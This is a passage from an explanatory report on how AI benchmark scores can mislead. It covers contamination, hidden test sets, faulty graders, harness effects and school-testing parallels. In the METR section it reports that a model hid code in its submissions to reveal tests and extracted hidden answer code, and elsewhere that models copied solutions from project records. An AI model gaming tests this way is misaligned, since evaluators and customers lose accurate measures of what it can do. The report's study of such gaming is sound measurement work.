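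Which account is right may matter little to a customer whose work developers already train for, but it matters more when the work is unusual. In the deep world, a higher score on a broad suite is good evidence that the model has also improved at the unusual work, while in the contingent world the model may not have improved at that work at all.

### What happens to the areas a suite leaves out

Suppose useful work has ten equally important areas and a suite measures eight of them. A developer trains for the suite and raises performance in each measured area by 10 points. Each of the other two areas then gains 10 points multiplied by the transfer rate, which is the fraction of an improvement that carries over.

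| Rate of transfer | Gain on the suite | Gain in each omitted area | Average gain over all ten areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | 7 |

In every row except the first, the average improvement is smaller than the gain on the suite, but it is still at least 7 points. Someone who needs one of the omitted areas could see the same gain as on the suite, no gain, or a decline. Transfer matters much more when the suite covers less. If the suite measured only one area in ten and the rate of transfer were 0.1, a 10-point gain on the suite would mean an average gain of 1.9 points.

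In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in employment contracts for jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Teachers paid according to test results have a reason to spend more time on the tested subjects and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking. The unmeasured work suffers when the tasks compete for the teacher's time and attention, but if effort on one task makes another easier, rewarding the measured task can help both.

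In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more extreme result for an AI system that optimises an incomplete goal. The goal includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. All the features depend on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, increasing one feature requires reducing another. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could reduce that feature further to increase one that its goal includes.

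Their example is a system that recommends online content. It has four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content, and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system's goal includes only the first two, which start at 2 each, while the others start at 6, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the first two can raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. If the system continues until the other two reach zero, the first two rise to about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1, below the original 16.

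Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can be unlimited, which requires that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Their results depend on three main assumptions:

- The features compete for limited resources.
- The system optimises its goal as far as possible.
- Nobody changes the goal.

Language models meet these conditions only partly. A developer has limited staff and computing power, and training a model for one task can make it worse at another. But training can also improve several skills together, and a larger budget can allow improvement in all areas at once. Developers stop long before they have raised scores as far as possible, and they notice when customers complain about something the tests left out. The theory therefore shows how omitted areas could get worse, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

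Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can get better results if, instead of keeping the goal fixed, they regularly update it to reflect how resources are being used. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly argues that designers should expect an AI system's goal to be incomplete, just as contracts routinely are. People who write contracts sometimes plan to renegotiate them when they know more. Designers of a test suite could likewise add tests for neglected areas before developers have spent years training for the existing ones.

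### Epoch's test for gaming

Ho and colleagues looked for evidence that developers had already raised their scores in this way. They labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading AI developers had publicly reported a score on it. If developers were gaming those benchmarks, or reporting only flattering results, models should look more capable on them than on the others.

Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine that developers had reported and ten that they had not. The researchers estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups, and they repeated the comparison with different anchors.

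On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. At the paper's estimate of 0.55 units a year, that is two to three months of progress. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across different anchors and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

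With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a larger effect. Ho and colleagues don't report its statistical power, but the average p-value allows a rough estimate. If random differences follow a bell curve, a difference would need to be about 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The test would detect a true difference of six to eight months only about 80% of the time. The result counts against very large differences, but is compatible with gaming worth several months of progress.

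The labels are also a poor guide to which benchmarks developers trained for. A company may report a score without having prepared for the test, and one company's report was enough to put the benchmark in the "optimized-for" group for every model. The Agent Company, which tests agents on office work, was in the other group, although developers may train models for such work without reporting that score. Such mistakes make the two groups more alike and hide part of any real difference.

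However, a difference between the groups would not prove gaming. Developers tend to focus on skills their customers want and to report benchmarks that measure those skills. Their models could do better on the reported benchmarks because they really are better at that work.

The test could also largely miss gaming that every developer does to the same degree, because of the formula behind the index. If preparation raises every model's score on a benchmark by a similar amount, the fitting program can account for the higher scores by lowering the benchmark's difficulty, D_b, while leaving the models' capabilities, C_m, almost unchanged. The test is better at finding models that have gained more than others.

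## How can test questions be kept out of training?

Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer prepared for, so one indirect way to look for gaming is to compare benchmarks that developers have reported with ones they haven't. Test builders can try to prevent that preparation by keeping the questions private, using questions newer than the model, generating new ones for each test, or setting problems that nobody has solved.

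| Questions | What this prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Memorising the items | Outsiders can't check the items for errors | Items leak during testing, or developers train on close imitations |
| Newer than the model | Memorising, even if every item is public | Someone has to keep finding new items | New items resemble old ones |
| Generated on demand | Memorising particular answers | The test can include only tasks that a program can write and grade | Developers train on the generator's output |
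| Unsolved | Copying a known solution | Solutions are hard to check, and most models score zero | Once somebody publishes a solution, later models can learn it |

None of these designs stops a developer from practising the same kind of task, though some make it harder.

### ARC Prize's hidden puzzles

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to public tasks doesn't give a model the answers to the others.

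*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes how the foundation divided up ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025:

- Public: 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks, which anyone can download.
- Semi-private: 120 tasks for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' computers.
- Private: 120 tasks for the foundation's competition. Contestants hand over their programs, which run offline for up to 12 hours on four graphics processors.

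The second set is only semi-private because nobody can test a commercial model without sending it the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires companies to agree not to keep the tasks, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time. It turns off web search during tests because a model's search could reveal a task. It also releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year to limit how long a leak matters.

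These precautions can leave a model without a score. In June 2026, Anthropic required users of its new model, Claude Fable 5, to let it retain data from their use. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests under that condition.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't hide what kind of tasks they are. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could prepare for hidden tasks using only the public ones:

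1. Ask a model to write new tasks of the same kind.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions with a program.
3. Train it on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeat.

Developers can generate millions of practice tasks, enough for most hidden ones to resemble something the model has practised. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with a small model trained partly on generated tasks. It scored only 24% on the private set, so the method was far from sufficient at that scale.

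The foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of practice for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC-AGI. Gemini had evidently seen ARC-AGI material, much of which is public. The quotation doesn't show how many similar tasks Google had trained it on, or how much that training raised its score.

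ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games that come without instructions. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. It also published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Coding agents have since scored close to 100% on those games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) treats this as a result about the public games only, partly because two of the models were released after the games and may have been trained on material about them.

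### When a developer owns the test

A private test prevents gaming only if the developers being compared can't see it. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, from The Decoder, reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this.

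Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it wrote this, after the o3 result. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians.

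*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Epoch AI comment about a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had to take the company's word, and OpenAI could have benefited without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

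Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Public tests contain errors too, but anyone can look for them. OpenAI found some when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

### Scores on visible and hidden questions

A model trained on the questions its developer can see should do worse on comparable questions the developer can't see. FrontierMath's withheld problems make it possible to check this for OpenAI's models. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark, and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld.

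Two papers give similar comparisons for ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose many solutions and a judge compares the reasoning behind them. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) tests open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| System and test | Visible questions | Hidden questions | Difference |
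|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% | −10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 25% | 55% | +30 |
| Judging system, ARC-AGI-2 | 76.1% | 72.9% | −3 |
| Open models, ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | 44% | −10 |

Neither FrontierMath difference is statistically significant. With only 53 hidden problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. On Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, which access to the solutions can't explain. The hidden problems there may have been easier for the model.

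Differences in difficulty are less of a concern with ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation says that its three evaluation sets differ in difficulty by less than one percentage point, based on the performance of people and AI systems. The judging system's designer had tuned it on the public evaluation tasks, so a somewhat lower score on the hidden tasks would be expected. But chance alone could produce a three-point gap, because a score on 120 tasks has a standard deviation of about four points.

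Running conditions are another likely cause of the open models' larger gap. The models had no time limit on the public tasks, but had 12 hours on slower hardware for the hidden ones. With their longest token budgets, they ran out of time before answering many items in the hidden set. One model that had nearly the same token budgets on both sets scored 44.5% on the public tasks and 44.0% on the hidden ones. The hardware still differed, but running conditions may explain most of the ten-point gap.

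The foundation uses gaps like these to decide whether to accept a score from an outside team. It allows a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the sets differ in difficulty, and even the people who build the sets can misjudge how hard they are. *ARC-AGI-3* describes that benchmark's hidden games as much harder than the public ones. In its later testing policy, the foundation describes the public games as harder, and it now expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

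A small gap between a model's scores on public and hidden questions can mean either that the model gained nothing from seeing the public questions, or that the hidden questions have leaked and raised both scores. ARC Prize Foundation therefore treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible warning sign. A new test written to match an existing one, such as GSM1k for school arithmetic, avoids this problem at first because nobody has had the chance to train on it.

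### Hide the questions, publish the design

The public has to trust whoever runs a private test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

Truong and colleagues base their approach on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy because people forget most of the questions they have seen, whereas a company can record every question sent to its model. The researchers therefore recommend replacing hidden questions regularly.

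They also use economic theory to argue for leaving developers somewhat uncertain about scoring. Suppose a developer knows that an organiser will weight the benchmarks in a suite in one of two ways, but not which. Preparing only for the benchmarks that count most under one scheme is then risky, so a cautious developer will spread its effort across more of them. In the result they cite, keeping the choice secret can work better than any published weighting if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the organiser about which scores it could raise most easily.

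Publishing a test's design helps outsiders spot conflicts of interest. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on private tests called SEAL. If the data and the tests share patterns, its customers could gain an advantage even when no question appears in both.

But developers can also use a published test design to decide what to train their models on. The ARC Prize Foundation already does nearly what Truong and colleagues propose, and it still thinks that leading models have trained on imitations of its tasks. Making the hidden games unlike the public ones reduces this problem, but outsiders then know less about what the test contains.

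### Questions newer than the model

A test can be public if its questions didn't exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records when each one came out, so testers can score a model on only the problems published after its training data ends. A model that does much worse on these than on earlier problems has probably memorised some of the earlier ones, although the later contests may also have been harder.

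SWE-rebench keeps collecting programming tasks from real software projects on GitHub and compares their dates with each model's release date. If some tasks are older than the model, the leaderboard marks the result as possibly contaminated.

Each question stays new for only a short time. To compare several models fairly, testers need questions newer than all of them, which may leave very few. If a benchmark adds 50 questions a month and the latest model is a month old, only 50 questions are usable, and a score near 50% will have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Testers also rely on developers to report truthfully when a model's training data ends.

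New questions may closely resemble old ones. People who set programming contests draw on the same techniques, and a new problem can be an old one with a different story. Spiesberger and colleagues found many such near-copies when they searched one model's training data. Checking dates rules out copies of the new question itself but doesn't show how much a model's success depends on near-copies from earlier contests.

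Test questions that resemble training data aren't always a problem, because real tasks often resemble earlier ones too. A company whose software has ordinary bugs wants a model that has learned from thousands of similar bugs.

Models with web access can also find published answers during a test, even if none were in their training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that web search is allowed on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and looking up mathematics papers is legitimate. But a published paper can make a private problem much easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. That problem accounts for about two points of the model's 38% score.

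### Questions generated on demand

A program can write new questions whenever someone takes the test. A simple program might fill in the blanks in "A train travels __ miles at __ miles an hour. How long does the journey take?" With a thousand possible values for each blank, it can produce a million questions, so memorising some of the answers will rarely help. All the questions require the same division, though, so a perfect score shows only that the model can recognise the problem and do the arithmetic.

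If developers have the program that generates a test's questions, they can make as much practice material as they like. They can do nearly the same by writing their own version of the program from a few sample questions. As with other training on a test's task, a high score from a model trained on this material would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses public generators to make new versions of ARC-AGI tasks. Each task also has a published solver, a program that applies its rule, so a contestant could build all the solvers into an entry and look up the right one each time. The benchmark's creators forbid this but admit that they can't prevent it.

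They therefore wrote new rules that only they have seen. To verify a result, they run the contestant's code on these rules themselves, so the hidden tasks never reach the contestant's computer. They also checked that the rules were new. None of 400 existing solvers could reproduce any of the candidate rules, but six candidates fit between one and three of the 1,920 public ARC-AGI tasks, so the researchers removed those six. They don't plan to change the remaining rules, because that would make earlier and later results impossible to compare.

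### Problems nobody has solved

One way to keep answers out of training is to use unsolved problems, since a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. In August 2026, Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom assembled a test from open problems associated with Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of them. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had produced it.

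There is no answer key, so models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent programs, and it solved three other problems at least once. These attempts and the original run cost more than $220,000 in total. Astra's first two successes were not luck, since it solved one of those problems in all six attempts and the other in all four.

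A score of zero on such a hard test is weak evidence of how models compare. A model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a true success rate of about 4%, which is higher than Astra's score. The choice of problems also reflects Bloom's tastes. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, and one new idea might help with several.

Models may also fail because translating a proof into Lean can be difficult. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in an 18-page proof written in ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed an advanced result not yet in Lean's library. A model that found such a proof could run out of money before it finished the translation. A success is easier to trust, but Adamczewski and Bloom caution that it need not involve a major new idea, since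 some famous problems may need only a small change to known methods.

The test becomes less secure as people and models solve its problems, because future models may train on the published solutions. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recommends leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. For a model whose training data ends after October, that would leave at most 51 problems.

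Another project, First Proof, uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. Models can write their proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions, and testing each new system takes the same effort again.

Open problems are a good test of whether AI can extend mathematics, but most ordinary jobs don't require a discovery, few have a program that can check the result, and many depend on finding out what a client wants. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero on the Erdős problems, yet Fable 5 completed more than twice as many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index as GPT-5.5.

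## What makes a score a fair estimate of performance in real use?

A company that wants to know how well a model would do a job can test it on tasks from that job, chosen at random. Suppose an insurer receives a million claims a year and wants a model to draft the first reply to each one. The insurer picks 300 recent claims at random, and experienced staff check the model's drafts. If the model would fail on 1% of all claims, the chance that it gets all 300 right is

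0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

A test of 300 claims would therefore miss the problem completely about 5% of the time. This is true however many claims the insurer receives, even a billion different ones, because every claim has the same chance of entering the sample. More generally, if a model passes all of n random tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

A test of a million public items can give a worse estimate than a small random sample if the items don't represent the work. Suppose 20% of the claims include scanned forms, and the model succeeds on 50% of those and 95% of the rest. Its true success rate is 86%. A test of a million typed claims would give a score of 95%, which is nine points too high, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. A test of 300 random claims would give a score near 86%, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

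People often choose test items because they are easy to get. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use numbers students can handle without a calculator. A model's score on these problems wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

### Limits of random sampling

The calculation for the insurer assumes the mix of claims stays the same. Once staff trust the model, they may give it claims they used to handle themselves. If it fails on 20% of these, and they come to make up a tenth of the total, its overall failure rate rises from 1% to 2.9%. The insurer would have to keep sampling claims to notice the rise.

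Rare failures are harder to find. A sample of 300 claims has a 97% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000. That may not matter if the failure is a clumsy sentence, but it does if the model sends one customer's medical records to another. The insurer would need about 30,000 random claims for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once. A more efficient approach is to test extra claims that involve medical records. It also helps to count serious failures separately, because in an average score a leaked record and a clumsy sentence each count as one failure.

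Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Suppose one branch in a hundred uses a form that the model always misreads. If the insurer takes 30 claims from each of ten random branches, it has 300 claims but a 90% chance of missing the problem, because 0.99^10 is about 0.90. Drawing the 300 claims at random from all branches would reduce that chance to about 5%.

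### Checking the grader

Even a representative test gives the wrong score if its grader makes mistakes. If a model really completes a fraction p of the tasks, and the grader accepts a fraction a of good answers and b of bad ones, the expected score is

ap + b(1 − p).

Suppose p, the share of answers that are good, is 60%. A grader that rejects 20% of good answers and every bad one gives a score of 48%. A grader that accepts every good answer and 30% of bad ones gives 72%.

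SWE-bench Pro has both kinds of mistake. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, just after describing that benchmark's flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

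An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI checked these in two ways. AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. It describes four main faults:

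- The tests demand details of implementation that the task doesn't mention, so they reject working solutions.
- The task leaves out a requirement that the hidden tests check.
- The tests check too little, so they accept incomplete solutions.
- The task description points the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Only tests that check too little make scores too high. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. The other faults mostly make scores too low, unless a model knows or guesses what the tests require. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

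*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. This is close to OpenAI's estimate once tasks with overly weak tests are excluded. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of later changes instead of solving the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organisation deletes those records and blocks network access when it runs the older benchmark.

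*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley got near-full marks on most of eight agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

Companies can make similar mistakes when they write their own tests. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes tests that the software consultancy EPAM built around three of its own applications. In one application, a model converts programs written for an Oracle database to run on another database, PostgreSQL. A converted program may install without errors and still give different results from the original. When the researchers compared 216 converted units with a real Oracle database, they could confirm only 108 as correct.

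They also had a language model judge whether conversions preserved the original meaning. When it judged the same items again, it changed its verdict on 16.2% of them, even with its randomness setting at zero. A tester can easily measure this instability by grading some answers twice. Another easy check that Grynets and colleagues use is to run a "null agent", which does no useful work, so the grader is faulty if the agent earns a good score.

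### Three time horizons for one model

When a model cheats on a test, its score depends on how the tester counts the cheating. METR, the non-profit that ran the programmer trials, also estimates models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

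| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The spread comes from different ways of counting cheating. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 attempts honestly, cheats on 50 and fails the other 20. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester excludes the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

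Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done as requested, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that found a shortcut might have managed the task without one. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can exploit the test, which helps in judging its dangers but is weak evidence of its ability to write software.

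METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believes, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the post, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. With so few long tasks, a different decision about one or two of them can greatly change the result.

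### The same model under two harnesses

A score also depends on the agent program that runs the model, called a harness or scaffold. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harnesses handled the model's memory differently.

With the Standard harness, the model writes its own visible notes and carries them through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they still fit. The table shows scores at four of the six reasoning effort levels that ARC Prize tested.

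| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two headline scores, although they also come from different effort levels. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness.

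OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also uses these settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

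OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize wants a common interface that gives every model the same help, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get from OpenAI's products, while the Standard harness gives a more even comparison between companies. That comparison may not be perfectly even, because a model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness removes that reasoning.

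ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but readers can still mix them up. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, and The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much real work, so an employer couldn't tell from either of Astra's scores how often it will succeed at a job.

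Harnesses affect scores on coding tests too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. Epoch AI suggests comparing models with a standard harness, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out the most a model can do. It warns that customising the harness for each model can turn into tuning for the test.

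The service that runs a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI tested open models through different hosting companies and found that some services cut answers short, returned nothing or limited the number of requests. It counted these errors as wrong answers in that experiment. A buyer using the same model through a different service could therefore get worse results than the published score suggests.

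Improvements don't always carry over between systems either. When Grynets and colleagues changed the configuration of a system that classifies users' requests, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment and fell by 3.4 in another, while a third showed no effect. A company that wants to predict its own results should therefore test the complete system it plans to use.

### Success half the time, or nearly always

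A harness and a grader can both be sound while the score still describes the wrong level of reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's horizon at both 50% and 80% success. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

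Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80% when (t/h)^b equals 1/4, and 99% when it equals 1/99. If b is 1 and h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours and the 99% horizon is about five minutes. The steepness varies, but a model that completes half of day-long tasks may be dependable only on very short ones.

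METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The estimate would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of bad tests, even a perfect model couldn't reach 99%.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on how long it takes to check its work and repair its mistakes. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, checking the model's version takes 10, and the employee starts again if it's wrong. With 50% reliability, the average time falls to 40 minutes, and with 80% it falls to 22. But if nobody checks and each mistake later takes ten hours to repair, a model with 80% reliability creates an average of two hours of repairs per task. It would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to save any time.

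An average success rate can also hide a predictable pattern. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group. An employer who could recognise the tasks on which it always succeeds would get much more from the model than its 50% success rate suggests.

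### How schools check for inflated scores

American schools offer a way to test whether rising scores reflect real improvement. States use their own tests to hold schools to account, so teachers have a reason to prepare pupils for them. Pupils in every state also take the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has much lower stakes for schools. If pupils are learning more, their scores should rise on both tests.

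Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, applied this check to Kentucky. Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the state gains "bogus". *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

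*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, from the research organisation RAND, similarly compared Texas's gains on the state test between 1994 and 1998 with those on NAEP, and raised serious questions about whether the state gains were valid. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that scores should rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a more general one. If schools teach more fractions and the state test includes more of them, pupils may really have improved at what the state wanted them to learn.

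*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that tests in many states overstated the trend on NAEP by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. That is about enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The paper lists several possible causes, including differences in what the tests measure, teaching to the test and cheating.

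They also found that about half of the variation in states' two-year NAEP changes was noise. So one state's disagreement with NAEP is weak evidence, while an average over hundreds of comparisons is much stronger.

The comparison also requires the same people to take both tests. Kentucky's NAEP gains were hard to interpret because the share of pupils left out of the assessment changed between 1994 and 1998. An analysis on the website of NCES, the federal education statistics agency, used state test scores to estimate how the pupils left out of NAEP would have done on it.

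Researchers could check AI models in much the same way:

1. Choose a benchmark whose scores developers publicise, and build a second test of the same skill in a different form. Developers should have nothing to gain from a high score on it.
2. Run an older and a newer model on both, with the same harness and the same rules for failed attempts.
3. Compare the gains.

Suppose the newer model scores 20 points higher on the benchmark but only 8 points higher on the outside test. With 500 items in each test, the difference between the gains would have a standard deviation of roughly three points, so luck would be unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. Comparing gains also corrects for much of any difference in difficulty between the tests, although a point can mean something different near the top of the scale.

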